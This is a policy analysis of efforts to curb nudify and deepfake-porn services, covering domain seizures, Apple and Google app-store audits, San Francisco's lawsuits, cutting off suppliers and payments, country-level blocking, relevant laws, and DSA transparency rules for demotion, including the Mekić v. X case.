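In June 2026 US federal authorities seized two web addresses used to publish hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, the first seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. French police also arrested someone in Nice and seized cryptocurrency, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey. In September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that it had seized the addresses of 12 sites with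 fakes of about 1,200 people. Nobody had been charged when Lane (2026) reported the seizure in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*.

Seizing a site's address does not by itself confiscate its pictures or money, so the operators of the 12 sites could reopen under other names if they kept copies. The operators of the first site have lost some money, and someone faces a criminal case. If arrests matter as much as Vu and colleagues think, imitations of the 12 sites should appear sooner than imitations of the first site. No one seems to have published traffic figures for either group, though outside researchers could still collect some.

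#### Few substitutes

In 2018 there were very few places to get deepfakes. Timmerman and colleagues looked for active communities besides MrDeepFakes and found only small or specialised groups and a Russian community on Telegram. By 2025 there were large general forums with sections for fakes, request boards, Telegram groups and more than a hundred nudify sites. This increase in alternatives could by itself explain why the Reddit ban reduced activity for years while the closure of MrDeepFakes had no visible effect on posting elsewhere.

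A lack of substitutes affects casual users most. On r/deepfakes, 95 percent of those who posted did so no more than ten times, and on MrDeepFakes 92.7 percent did. Kiwi Farms lost most of its casual users because the forum was unreliable for a few weeks and they had little reason to persevere. A casual nudify customer, by contrast, can repeat the search and click on the next result. So a shutdown should work better if search engines remove similar services from the first page of results at the same time. No study seems to have tested this combination, but the DDoS-for-hire results and the film piracy experiment both suggest it would help.

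#### Repeated action

The evidence that authorities should keep shutting sites down is the weakest of the four. The second wave against DDoS-for-hire services barely reduced attacks, and every site came back, presumably because operators had prepared spare addresses by then. But Vu, Collier and colleagues found from forum and Telegram chats that the operation had a cumulative effect on morale. Customers felt less safe and some operators left the market.

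Deepfake makers had similar worries long before MrDeepFakes closed. After another deepfake site disappeared in August 2018, a member doubted that the community could survive another such loss. It survived, but members expected each new group to be banned, and some refused to use anything other than the site they were already on. Repeated bans had kept a large part of the community in one place.

The campaign against Kiwi Farms faded because it relied on volunteers and reluctant companies. Repeated action against deepfake sites would be easier to sustain in one respect, because operators of the 38 dedicated sites found in early 2026 used many of the same suppliers. Cloudflare came up most often in the researchers' searches for hosting providers, Google for security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail for email, according to Novaknown. A rule against deepfake sites at one of these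 companies would apply to many sites at once and to any new address an operator registered, whereas a seizure order covers only the addresses listed in it. Operators could still switch to suppliers with no such rule, as Kiwi Farms did, but each switch would take time and lose them some casual visitors.

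## Removing apps, suing operators and blocking access

Apple and Google have more power over a nudify app than any single company has over a nudify website. Ding and colleagues group app stores with search engines and advertising platforms as places where people discover these tools. But a store also reviews each app before publishing it, delivers it to the phone and often handles payments.

### Three audits of the app stores

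The Tech Transparency Project audited the Apple and Google app stores three times in 2026. Its testers searched for apps, installed them and tried to undress women in photos, using AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. It published the results in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* in October.

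| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | Obvious terms, plus a list from CNBC | 7 terms, first 10 results | 14 terms, first 15 results |
| Nudify apps found | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple | 20 on Google, 18 on Apple | 135 in total |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Google's removals afterwards | 31 | 7 | Some |
| Apple's removals afterwards | 27 | 15 | Some |

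The jump in October does not prove that nudify apps are multiplying, because the testers looked at up to 210 results per account, three times as many as in April. The download figures also include people who use an app for other purposes. One app in the January audit had over 10 million downloads and was for trying on clothes. Its Polish developer said that it was not meant to undress anyone, and released a stricter Android version the same day.

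In January, Apple and Google each removed more than half of the apps on the list, but they acted after journalists and researchers had sent them the names. In April, the testers found three of the January apps again. Two of the three would no longer show a woman naked but still put her in a bikini. The threat of removal had apparently changed these two apps. For a general photo editor, that may be better than removal, because people can keep using it for other things.

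The April audit found that the stores' own systems were promoting apps that their rules forbid. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for a nudify app, and Apple sells and places those ads itself. In two of the Google searches, a scrolling row of sponsored apps included one that offered paying subscribers a template for undressing "a real person". Both stores also suggested search terms as the testers typed, and some led to more nudify apps. Apple and Google could have stopped the ads and suggestions without deciding whether to remove any app.

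The stores did act on the search terms. Terms that had worked for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue in March returned nothing in June, and by October both stores blocked four of the most obvious words. The October testers therefore found the 135 apps through the remaining terms, several of which were ordinary phrases for editing photos or making videos.

The October accounts belonged to a fictional 13-year-old boy, who could download dozens of the apps with or without parental controls. Both companies base age ratings on what developers report about their apps, so a filter that allows only apps rated for 13-year-olds lets through any nudify app whose developer has understated its content. In April, 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Google replied that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store.

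Three days after the testers asked Apple for comment on the October findings, the company added "nonconsensual intimate imagery" to the content that apps may not generate. It also tightened its rule against hidden features. Apple had already removed such apps under its general ban on offensive material, so the new wording probably matters less than how often Apple tests apps.

Regular testing would uncover many more apps that can make fake nudes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps from Apple's and Google's stores by hand, according to Indicator, and found that 109 could make them. Another 16 blocked some attempts but not all. The remaining 30 blocked every attempt, which shows that a developer can offer face-swapping without offering nudes. Apple and Google could require every face-swap app to pass such a test before listing it. This would be stricter than removing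 apps marketed as nudifiers but milder than banning all face-swap apps.

### Apps that change after review

Testing an app before listing it doesn't help if the app behaves differently afterwards. In November 2026 WIRED published an investigation of more than 400 connected apps and web domains that hid deepfake generators behind ordinary services. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) describes apps that offered pet portraits, language lessons or fitness coaching. Once downloaded, an app sent a remote server the phone's language, the source that had referred the user and a unique identifier. The server's response determined whether the app showed the advertised features or the hidden ones.

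Arriving from a Facebook or Instagram ad for deepfakes probably changed what the app showed, though the researchers did not establish every condition that triggered the change. A reviewer who opened the app directly could see a harmless pet-portrait maker, while a customer who clicked the ad saw a tool for making sexual images and scenes of assault from uploaded photos.

Apple gave a somewhat different explanation. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that Apple told WIRED the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers later replaced the website from which the apps took their content. Both accounts may be true, since both tricks rely on the content being on the developer's server and not in the app that Apple approved. To catch both, Apple would have to repeat its reviews after approval and do some of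 them on an ordinary phone after following the developer's own ads.

Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED sent it the details. The other 380 or so in the total include websites and Android apps, so not all of them were Apple's to remove. Google had already removed most of the apps that the researchers identified in its store before WIRED got in touch, so its own checks seem to have caught some of them. By then, 27 of the apps had been downloaded more than 350,000 times in total. One accounted for over 100,000 of those downloads, and the other 26 averaged fewer than 10,000 each.

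Each app has so few downloads that the operator loses little when one is removed. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, attributed the whole network to a single operator with hundreds of "disposable apps and domains". Meta had taken action against thousands of accounts that advertised similar apps, but new ones were still appearing as WIRED finished its work.

The stores would probably do better to act against the operator than to remove apps one at a time. The researchers connected the apps from outside, and Apple and Google have developer accounts and payment records that nobody else can see. WIRED reported that customers could pay through Apple Pay and Google Pay. Banning everyone behind those accounts would hurt the operator far more than removing 19 apps, though the operator might well find new people to register accounts.

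### What removal does to existing users

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads there but leaves the copies already on people's phones. The October testers found that removed apps kept working, presumably because the developers' servers were still making the images. Removal therefore changes nothing at first for existing users, much like de-indexing a website they have bookmarked.

The earlier model of monthly users roughly shows how long this matters. If an app keeps 52.5 percent of its users each month, the rate assumed for websites, and gets no new ones, about 14 percent remain after three months. If it keeps 80 percent, which is plausible if people have paid for a yearly subscription, about half remain after three months and a quarter after six. During that time, the operator can send the remaining users to a website or a new app. Cutting off the server or the payments would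 affect these users immediately.

New users can also find these tools outside app stores and social media. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used nudify tools to make at least one image of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. The survey's leader, Chad Steel, thinks action by app stores and social media may have limited impact because many teenagers already know how to reach the tools directly or through messaging apps, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026).

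Steel's figures are surprisingly high. In the survey that 404 Media cited, only one in ten minors said that friends or classmates had made such images of other children. Steel's figures may be higher partly because they include pictures that teenagers made of themselves. Even if they are right, they describe teenagers who have already found a tool, and removing apps from the stores should have more effect on those who haven't.

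### Suing the operators

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. Chiu said people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. Two of his lawyers, both mothers of teenage daughters, came up with the idea after reading about girls whose classmates had targeted them.

Victims have seldom been able to bring such cases themselves. Chiu explained in an interview for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) that it is almost impossible to work out which site made a particular image. A public authority can sue over the business itself, without having to prove that link for one victim.

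By February 2026, a year and a half after the suit began, 11 of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California". The city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit, and two of them had settled. It expected default judgments, which a court grants when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more. It was still trying to serve another defendant.

Eleven of 16 is a high proportion, but it is hard to say how much use the closures prevented. The phrase "at least in California" means that some of the sites may only have stopped serving Californians, who could then disguise their location. Nobody seems to have published the traffic to these sites before and after they closed. Chiu's 200 million visits work out at about 33 million a month, while Indicator counted just over 10 million to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. The difference is not a reliable measure of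 any fall in use, because the lists of sites are different and several operators had spread their customers over new addresses in the meantime.

The structure of these companies makes lawsuits slow. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could identify only 14 corporate entities behind the 181 sites it studied, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership. One of the busiest services had companies in both England and Belize, and Estonian law governed its terms of service. One company collected the money and another provided the service, so a court with jurisdiction over the first might not be able to stop the second.

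Apple and Google, by contrast, have offices and lawyers, and reputations to protect. In May 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition of 55 civil society groups that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies. In July, Chiu sent them cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026), Chiu gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers, and the demand focused on payments rather than content moderation.

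There is a good legal reason to concentrate on payments. American law protects companies from most liability for what other people publish through their services, and Apple and Google would probably rely on that protection if Chiu accused them only of listing the apps. But they take a share of the money themselves. They keep up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, so they could have received as much as $35 million of the $117 million that the January apps had earned.

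Apple removed several nudify apps within days, according to Pal (2026), *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*. The letters worked much faster than the lawsuit and cost the city far less. But they named only 13 apps, and in October the testers found 135. Chiu's letters are most useful if they make the companies look for other such apps themselves. Chiu also wrote to Meta in September about ads containing suspected AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

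### Cutting off suppliers

A nudify site removed from an app store or search engine still has its suppliers, and most of the sites share a few of them. Of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 181 sites, 104 used Cloudflare and another 28 used Vercel, a company that hosts websites, so roughly three-quarters depended on one of these two companies for delivery. Google and the non-profit Let's Encrypt had issued the security certificates for 88 percent of the sites. Nine sites shared a single internet address and another ten shared a single Vercel address, so a host that looked into one complaint could find several more sites at the same address.

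A host can take a site offline, but the operator can bring it back at the same address by moving the files to another host. The institute found that the most common software setup on these sites makes such a move quick. A registrar controls the address itself. If Namecheap suspended the 65 addresses it had registered, returning customers would have to find each site's new address. Direct visits make up just over half of the traffic to the largest sites. Suspending addresses therefore looks more effective than ending hosting at keeping returning customers away, especially if search engines hide the replacements.

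Google could also withdraw its sign-in button, which Lakatos found on 53 of 85 sites. Customers who had always signed in with Google would lose access to their accounts and any unspent credits until the operator set up another login, which a competent one could do in a day or so. Many casual users might still give up when they couldn't sign in, and Google could withdraw the button again whenever the operator re-registered.

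Nobody seems to have measured how losing a supplier affects visits to these services or the number of fakes. The best-known case is MrDeepFakes, which closed after a supplier withdrew. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* found that posting on other sites did not fall afterwards. A nudify service is easier to rebuild than a video library like MrDeepFakes, so losing a supplier should do it less harm.

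#### Payments and cryptocurrency

Payment companies can hurt an operator without taking the site offline, because a service that can't collect money has little reason to offer free images. The institute's automated scan found references to Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14. The scan did not check whether these companies processed payments there.

Some operators seem to have already prepared for losing card payments by using checkouts that accept cards but settle in cryptocurrency. The card company may see only a purchase from the intermediary that converts the money. To stop the payments, it would have to refuse or police the intermediary, which presumably has many lawful customers.

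One service with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruited people to take payments through their personal accounts on ordinary payment apps and pass the money on, advertising earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. These people are probably a weak point, because each has a real name and an account that the payment app can close. The service also has to pay them enough to take the risk, which reduces its profit even if nobody is caught.

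Direct payment in cryptocurrency is harder to stop but also harder to use. The scan found references to it on only 24 of the 181 sites, which is probably an undercount because some payment processors generate a new address for each transaction. Without card options, customers who already own cryptocurrency could keep paying, but a teenager with a debit card would have much more trouble, so the remaining customers would be fewer and more determined.

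Apple and Google may earn money from nudify bots that are in neither of their app stores. People can buy Telegram Stars through the two companies' payment systems, and most of the Telegram nudify bots that the institute studied accept Stars. Apple and Google can't easily tell what a customer will spend Stars on, so Telegram is best placed to act, by refusing to let these bots accept payments.

### Blocking access in one country

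In September 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online safety, formally warned a British-based company behind several popular nudify sites. The sites were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and the regulator said the company had failed to prevent people from using them to make child sexual abuse material. In November the company withdrew its services from Australia.

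This was a quick result against a foreign operator. The warning was only the first step towards a fine of up to A$49.5 million, and the company probably lost little by leaving because Australians were a small part of its traffic. A regulator might find it harder to drive a service out of its largest market. There are no published figures on what the Australian customers did afterwards. They could have used a virtual private network to reach the same sites, or gone to one of the many others that still served Australia.

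The best evidence on that choice comes from film and television piracy in Britain, where courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites in several rounds. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. Both groups experienced the same changes in films and streaming services, so a difference that appeared after a block was probably due to the block.

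| Year | Sites blocked | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Pirate Bay, then the dominant site | Visited other pirate sites and VPN sites more, with no increase in legal viewing |
| 2013 | 19 | Used legal streaming services more |
| 2014 | 53 | Pirated less overall and used legal streaming services more |

After the 2014 round, visits to the blocked sites fell by about 90 percent, and total piracy by their users fell by about 22 percent. The researchers found no increase in these users' visits to pirate sites that were still open. If that is right, the 53 blocked sites had supplied only about a quarter of these users' piracy (0.22 ÷ 0.9 = 0.24), and the rest continued as before.

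In the Australian case, as with the block on The Pirate Bay, one supplier disappeared while its rivals remained. The British studies suggest that a regulator would have to act against many nudify sites at once to cut total use. Blocking the ten largest would still leave about 150 open to British customers. Blocking all of them would be possible, since the courts had ordered blocks on more than 70 pirate sites by the end of 2014, but the list would need constant updating because nudify operators can easily open new addresses.

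Some of the fall in piracy probably depended on legal alternatives such as Netflix. Nudify customers have no such alternative, so blocking 50 nudify sites might achieve less than blocking 53 pirate sites did. Danaher's co-authors Michael Smith and Rahul Telang also ran the search-engine experiment on piracy, and the same caution about film industry funding applies.

### What the laws cover

Whether authorities can order any of these measures depends on whether the law covers tools or only images. The main American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, covers images. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and it makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, sexual images of a person without their consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing that duty in May 2026, according to Claims Journal.

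The Act can be used against a hosting site, and federal authorities seized two web addresses under it in June 2026. But a nudify service that gives the image only to its customer publishes nothing, so the Act does not obviously apply to it.

British law covers more of the chain.

| | Making a fake | Sharing a fake | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered | Crime | Not covered |
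| Britain | Crime, as is asking someone to make one | Crime | Crime under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 |
| European Union, 2024 directive on violence against women | Covered only if the maker also publishes it | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | Not covered |

Under the British ban on supplying nudify tools, prosecutors do not have to prove that a particular customer harmed a particular woman. The Act also requires reported intimate images to be removed within 48 hours. It does not solve the problem of reaching suppliers abroad, though, and the institute says its effectiveness remains to be seen. Some operators use British companies and addresses to look respectable, and prosecutors may find these easier to pursue than the operators themselves.

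Photo editors and face-swap apps are harder to cover with a ban on tools. Their developers can reasonably say their products are for something else, even though 109 of 155 face-swap apps will make a fake nude. If the ban covers only services that advertise undressing, operators can change their advertising, as many of those in the app stores already have. If it covers every app that can make a fake nude, developers will have to test their products and block such requests, as 30 of the 155 already seem to do.

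In 2026 EU legislators moved to ban nudify systems under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Such a ban applies to the tool itself, unlike the 2024 directive. Australia's government announced in 2025 that it wanted to effectively ban nudify tools and make technology platforms responsible for keeping them out, according to Indicator. A practical advantage of making platforms responsible is that a government can find them.

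Britain has not put the same duty on app stores. Its Online Safety Act requires social platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, but treats app stores only as ancillary services. Ofcom, the regulator, must report on children's use of the stores but can't require them to carry out the same risk assessments. The institute wants ministers to use their powers to bring the stores fully under the Act, as they are under the EU's Digital Services Act. Apple and Google have described their app checks in the risk assessments that EU law requires, yet the institute found that the ten most popular nudify services were also available in the EU.

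## Hidden decisions: notice, appeal and outside checks

After Apple removes a nudify app, anyone can search the store and see that it is gone. If Google demotes a nudify site, the site still appears in search results, but lower, and outsiders can't tell why. The operator may notice fewer visitors, but a new rival or a routine ranking update could have the same effect.

In *An end to shadow banning?*, the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen (2023) explains why deletion is easier to notice than demotion. A deleted post gets no views, likes or replies, so an author with any audience soon notices, and can check by logging out or asking a friend to look. A demoted post still gets some views, and because view counts go up and down anyway, its author may not notice the drop. A platform could make a demotion even harder to spot by lowering the post gradually.

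De-indexing is much easier to detect than demotion, because someone can search for the exact name or address and see whether it comes up. Researchers built tools that automated this test for Twitter accounts.

The word "shadowban" now commonly means any silent reduction in visibility. It first described a trick on web forums, where a banned user could keep posting without realising that nobody else saw the posts.

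### Who needs to know

A site owner or author first needs to know that a restriction exists. Leerssen distinguishes unexplained sanctions, which people can at least complain about, from secret ones, which rule out almost any challenge. Notice matters even if few people worry about the rights of nudify operators, because search engines and platforms also rank photo editors, forums and adult performers' pages, and software will mistake some of these for nudify services.

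Victims can check a removal more easily than a demotion. If a woman reports a fake of herself and the platform or search engine demotes it, she can check only by searching, and the results depend on her wording, country and filter settings. A page that ranks 60th for her may rank fifth for someone who adds a word to the search. If the company had removed the page, she could open the link or search for its address and get a clear answer.

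The public needs enough information to judge whether a company kept its promise. Google said in 2024 that its changes had cut exposure to explicit images on certain searches by over 70 percent. YouTube made a similar claim in 2019, saying that Americans were spending 70 percent less time on average watching "borderline" videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. Outsiders can hardly confirm YouTube's figure, because YouTube also decides which videos are borderline. If its software misses a conspiracy video, the figure leaves out the time people spend watching it. Google's figure may have the same weakness.

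### Why reduction needs the same scrutiny as removal

In *Do Not Recommend?*, Gillespie (2022) uses YouTube's claim as one example to argue that reducing content's reach is a form of content moderation. Tarleton Gillespie, who works at Microsoft Research, drew on company documents and informal conversations with a dozen or more employees of five platforms. Readers can't check the conversations, but he supports the details he gives with published evidence.

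Platforms usually treat moderation and recommendation as separate jobs, with one team deleting posts that break the rules and another choosing what to show people. Gillespie argues that both teams decide whose speech reaches an audience. A company that demotes a post because of its content has judged that speech, just as it would by deleting the post. People should therefore ask the same questions about both decisions, including who made them, by what criteria and which groups they affect most.

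He describes three forms of reduction. A platform can leave an item out of the pool it picks recommendations from, keep it in the pool but rank it lower, or do either for only some users. The last form makes outside testing difficult, because a researcher in Copenhagen might see clean results while a teenager in another country does not.

Gillespie thinks reduction may be the most mature step platforms have taken, but his contacts also gave him less noble reasons for it. Demoting a post attracts fewer accusations of censorship than deleting it, and the platform can keep earning money from people who seek the post out.

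Leerssen points out that platforms tend to demote doubtful cases and remove clear ones, so the people with the best grounds for complaint are the least likely to know it. The same applies to nudify tools. If search engines de-index the dedicated sites and only demote general photo editors, the editors' developers are the ones who most need to be notified.

#### What counts as a demotion

To notify users that a post has been demoted, a platform must first define demotion, but ranking has no obvious baseline to measure it against. Every post ranks above some posts and below others, and how many people see it tomorrow depends partly on who sees it today. Gillespie concludes that posts have no "normal" reach, so a platform can't say how many people would otherwise have seen a demoted post.

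Leerssen replies that a platform can still say whether it demoted a post. Facebook, for example, first gathers several hundred posts that might interest a user, then scores them by how likely the user is to engage with them. Separate software then lowers the scores of posts that may be spam or close to breaking the rules. In simplified form:

> final score = relevance score × penalty

A post with a relevance score of 0.8 and a penalty of 1 keeps a final score of 0.8, because the two numbers are multiplied. If the software flags the post as a possible rule violation and sets the penalty at 0.2, the score falls to 0.16. Under this definition, the penalty is the demotion, and Facebook has a record of it even if nobody can calculate how many views the author lost.

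The definition does not cover changes to the relevance score itself. Facebook at first counted an "Angry" reaction more than a "Like", but cut its value to zero after finding that angry reactions often went with low-quality posts and disinformation. Posts that made people angry then lost reach without any penalty, and Leerssen accepts that a rule about demotion would not cover this.

Google's practice of ranking a site lower after many removals could count as either demotion or ordinary ranking. If Google applies a separate penalty, it has demoted the site, but if it includes the removals in an ordinary quality score, it could argue that it has only ranked the site.

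### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the first major law to regulate demotion as well as removal. Article 17 requires a hosting service, which stores content its users provide, to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes, demotes or otherwise restricts the user's content for being illegal or against the service's rules. The statement must set out what the service did, the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how the user can appeal. The user must receive it by the date the restriction begins.

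A user of an online platform can then complain to the company, and after that go to an outside dispute body or a court. Anyone who reports illegal content, including a victim, must get a decision and can also complain to the company if it leaves the content up. But the Act doesn't require anyone to tell a victim about a demotion she did not ask for.

The duties fall less evenly on search engines.

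| Duty | Large social platforms | Large search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Publish moderation rules | Yes | Yes |
| Send a statement of reasons for a demotion | Yes | Unclear |
| Handle complaints from affected users | Yes | Unclear |
| File statements in a public database | Yes | Unclear |
| Assess and reduce serious risks to society | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Yes | Yes |
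| Give data to approved researchers | Yes | Yes |

The Act treats search engines as a kind of intermediary without settling whether they are also "hosting services". They store copies of web pages, but the owners of those pages did not ask them to. Article 17 also protects only recipients of a service, and Microsoft's position is that site owners are not recipients of Bing's. A nudify operator whose site drops in Bing's results therefore probably gets no notice, and neither does a photo-editing site that Bing has misjudged.

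Researchers disagree about who must file statements of reasons. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) write in *The DSA Transparency Database* that the largest search engines must, although the DSA article on this duty refers to hosting services. A court or the European Commission may have to settle the question.

Search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU clearly have to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence. Their measures must be effective, and Digitalt Ansvar doubts that Google's demotion of deepfake sites meets that standard. In 2024 it complained to the Danish regulator, which passed the complaint to the Irish regulator. It also wants the yearly EU report on good practice to adopt its recommendation on de-indexing, which would give regulators a benchmark without a change in the law.

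#### The exceptions

A company doesn't need to send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if it acted on an order from a public authority, or if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", meaning advertising spam.

The spam exception probably covers much of the automated promotion of nudify tools, since thousands of accounts pretending to be amazed by the same tool are posting deceptive, high-volume commercial content. An affiliate who posts a few honest links a week would be entitled to a notice. Leerssen criticises the word "deceptive" because spam can be accurate and still unwelcome, and checking the truth of millions of posts is a heavy burden. He would also consider allowing secrecy on other grounds, such as how serious the violation is or whether the account is brand new. An older EU regulation for business users allows platforms to withhold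 reasons from those who repeatedly break the rules.

Users in the EU have the right to a statement. Companies may extend it to others for convenience. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), a critique by an American think tank, observes that companies working under many sets of rules often follow the strictest.

### What the database shows

Platforms have filed statements of reasons in a public database since 25 September 2023. In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) analysed the 156 million statements that eight large social platforms filed in the first two months.

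| Action | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Content removed | 55.15% |
| Content demoted | 25.15% |
| Account suspended | 14.96% |
| Everything else | 4.74% |

These companies reported about 86 million removals and 39 million demotions in two months, so demotion was already routine. The split between the two mostly reflects TikTok's practice, because TikTok filed 64 percent of the statements. Pinterest mainly demoted posts, while most of the others mainly removed them or suspended accounts.

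The database did not show whether X had hidden a post or deleted it. X described 71 percent of the content it acted on as "not suitable for work", and its rules allowed either response for such content. It also labelled 99.83 percent of the content as synthetic media, a category meant for AI-made material, so any count of sexual deepfakes on X based on these records would have been meaningless.

Trujillo and colleagues then examined 353 million statements from the same eight platforms over the first 100 days and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. They also blamed the database's design, which did not always fit what the platforms had to report.

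These figures are three years old, and reporting may have improved since. But the database still doesn't contain the posts, so outsiders can't judge whether a decision was right. It also depends on what companies choose to report, and a platform that hides a post without telling its author probably doesn't report the decision either.

### X's restriction of Danny Mekić

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy campaigner in Amsterdam, shared a news report on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. X's automated system wrongly linked the post to child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting the account to people who typed his name, and kept his posts out of search results and the feeds of people who did not follow him.

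X did not tell him about the restriction. He learned of it on 13 October from other users who could no longer find him. He wrote to X and got a standard reply. He then sued under the European Small Claims Procedure, which covers claims of up to €5,000, and represented himself. In January 2024 X's representative confirmed the restriction in a letter and said that the post had broken no rule.

X argued that the user had kept the main functions of his account, that it had restricted an account rather than "specific information", and that it could not send notices of such restrictions at its scale. On 5 July 2024 the Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected all three arguments and found that X had breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. It reasoned that hiding a whole account also hides every post on it, and that the Act expects more transparency from large platforms.

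The finding had few consequences. The court refused to formally declare the breach, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him and had not claimed any harm from the lack of notice. It did rule that X had broken its contract with him, since he paid for a Premium account, and awarded him $1.87, about six days of the $9.68 monthly fee. A user with a free account would have had no fee to reclaim. The court also ordered X to give Mekić a proper contact point, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

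X's restriction was also the easiest kind to prove. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, notes that anyone could type Mekić's name and see that he was missing, whereas a user whose posts X had only ranked lower would struggle to prove it in court. He thinks such users will have to rely on regulators, auditors and researchers with access to the platform's data. He also mentions a Belgian politician who won €27,279 from Meta under data protection law for undisclosed restrictions, which suggests that courts may award more than a token sum.

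The case also casts doubt on X's entries in the public database. X restricted Mekić during the two months that Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied. It reported in the database that people, not software, had made all its moderation decisions, but it told the court that automated mechanisms could restrict a post's reach.

Mekić also used data protection law to ask X for its internal notes about him. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), X handed over about 10 percent of his data and withheld the rest, citing trade secrets. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in April 2026, two and a half years after the restriction, which had lasted about a week. X faces a fine of €4,000 for each day it doesn't comply.

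### When demotion hits the wrong page

X's software wrongly treated criticism of a law on child abuse material as a sign of the abuse itself. Pages that help people deal with synthetic intimate imagery could be misclassified in the same way, because they use the same words as the services that make it. A victims' support page has to mention fake nudes and may name the tools that make them. A sex education page for teenagers uses sexual terms alongside references to young people.

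Rules based on search phrases could also hide such pages. Tumblr, a blogging site, used to return no results for tags it considered explicit, so searches for those tags left out every post that carried them, whatever the post contained. Software that judges images also makes mistakes. Leerssen mentions a Facebook system that rejected a picture of onions as overtly sexual.

Adult performers have a further problem. An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so, as Digitalt Ansvar points out, nobody can tell lawful from unlawful material just by looking at it. Some of the results in its Google audit were videos on large pornography sites that don't specialise in fakes. If Google demoted one of these sites because of fakes its users had uploaded, performers who had posted their own videos there would lose visitors too.

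Gillespie notes that sex workers who accuse platforms of shadowbanning have to gather the evidence themselves. Black creators on TikTok and LGBTQ+ creators on Instagram have made similar complaints, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Smoke on a shadowy background*.

Complaints are weak evidence of how often platforms shadowban users. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, studied a Reddit community where a bot tells anyone who posts whether Reddit has shadowbanned them. Over a decade, 52,539 people posted there 94,173 times, and in 96.6 percent of cases Reddit had not shadowbanned the poster. In a later survey of 500 users, 16 percent said they had become suspicious because their posts got less response than they expected.

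The Reddit bot checks only for the old kind of shadowban, which hides everything a person posts, so some of these users may have had single posts removed or demoted. People also post there for other reasons, including curiosity. Still, most people who suspect a shadowban are probably wrong, and they cannot find out if platforms keep these decisions secret. The bot shows that a simple yes or no is easy to provide.

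#### Does removal make fewer mistakes?

Removal probably goes wrong less often per decision, because companies usually demand stronger evidence for it, as Facebook does with its higher threshold for deletion. The lower a company sets the bar, the more innocent posts it catches. But each wrongful removal costs the author more, so the total damage depends on three things:

> traffic lost through mistakes = number of mistakes × share of visits lost × months until correction

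Suppose a search engine de-indexes 100 obvious nudify sites and gets two wrong. Each of the two loses 25 percent of its visits for a month, until its owner complains and the search engine restores it. Together they lose half a month of one site's traffic (2 × 0.25 × 1). The search engine also demotes 200 doubtful sites, 20 of them wrongly. Each of those 20 loses 18 percent of its visits for a year, because its owner never finds out. Together they lose about 43 months of one site's traffic (20 × 0.18 × 12).

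I chose figures that favour removal, but the time until correction matters a great deal whatever figures are used. If the owners of the demoted sites got a notice and a decision within a month, their loss would fall to under four months' traffic. If the owners of the two de-indexed sites got no answer for a year, their loss would rise to six months' traffic. Removal is safer only if owners notice it and have somewhere to appeal. Even then, a site that gets most of its visits from search might not survive a month out of the index.

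Nobody seems to have measured how often companies make mistakes when they use demotion or removal against nudify services. Counts of successful appeals would help, but a company that doesn't tell people about demotions will get few appeals and can then report a low error rate.

### The case for secrecy

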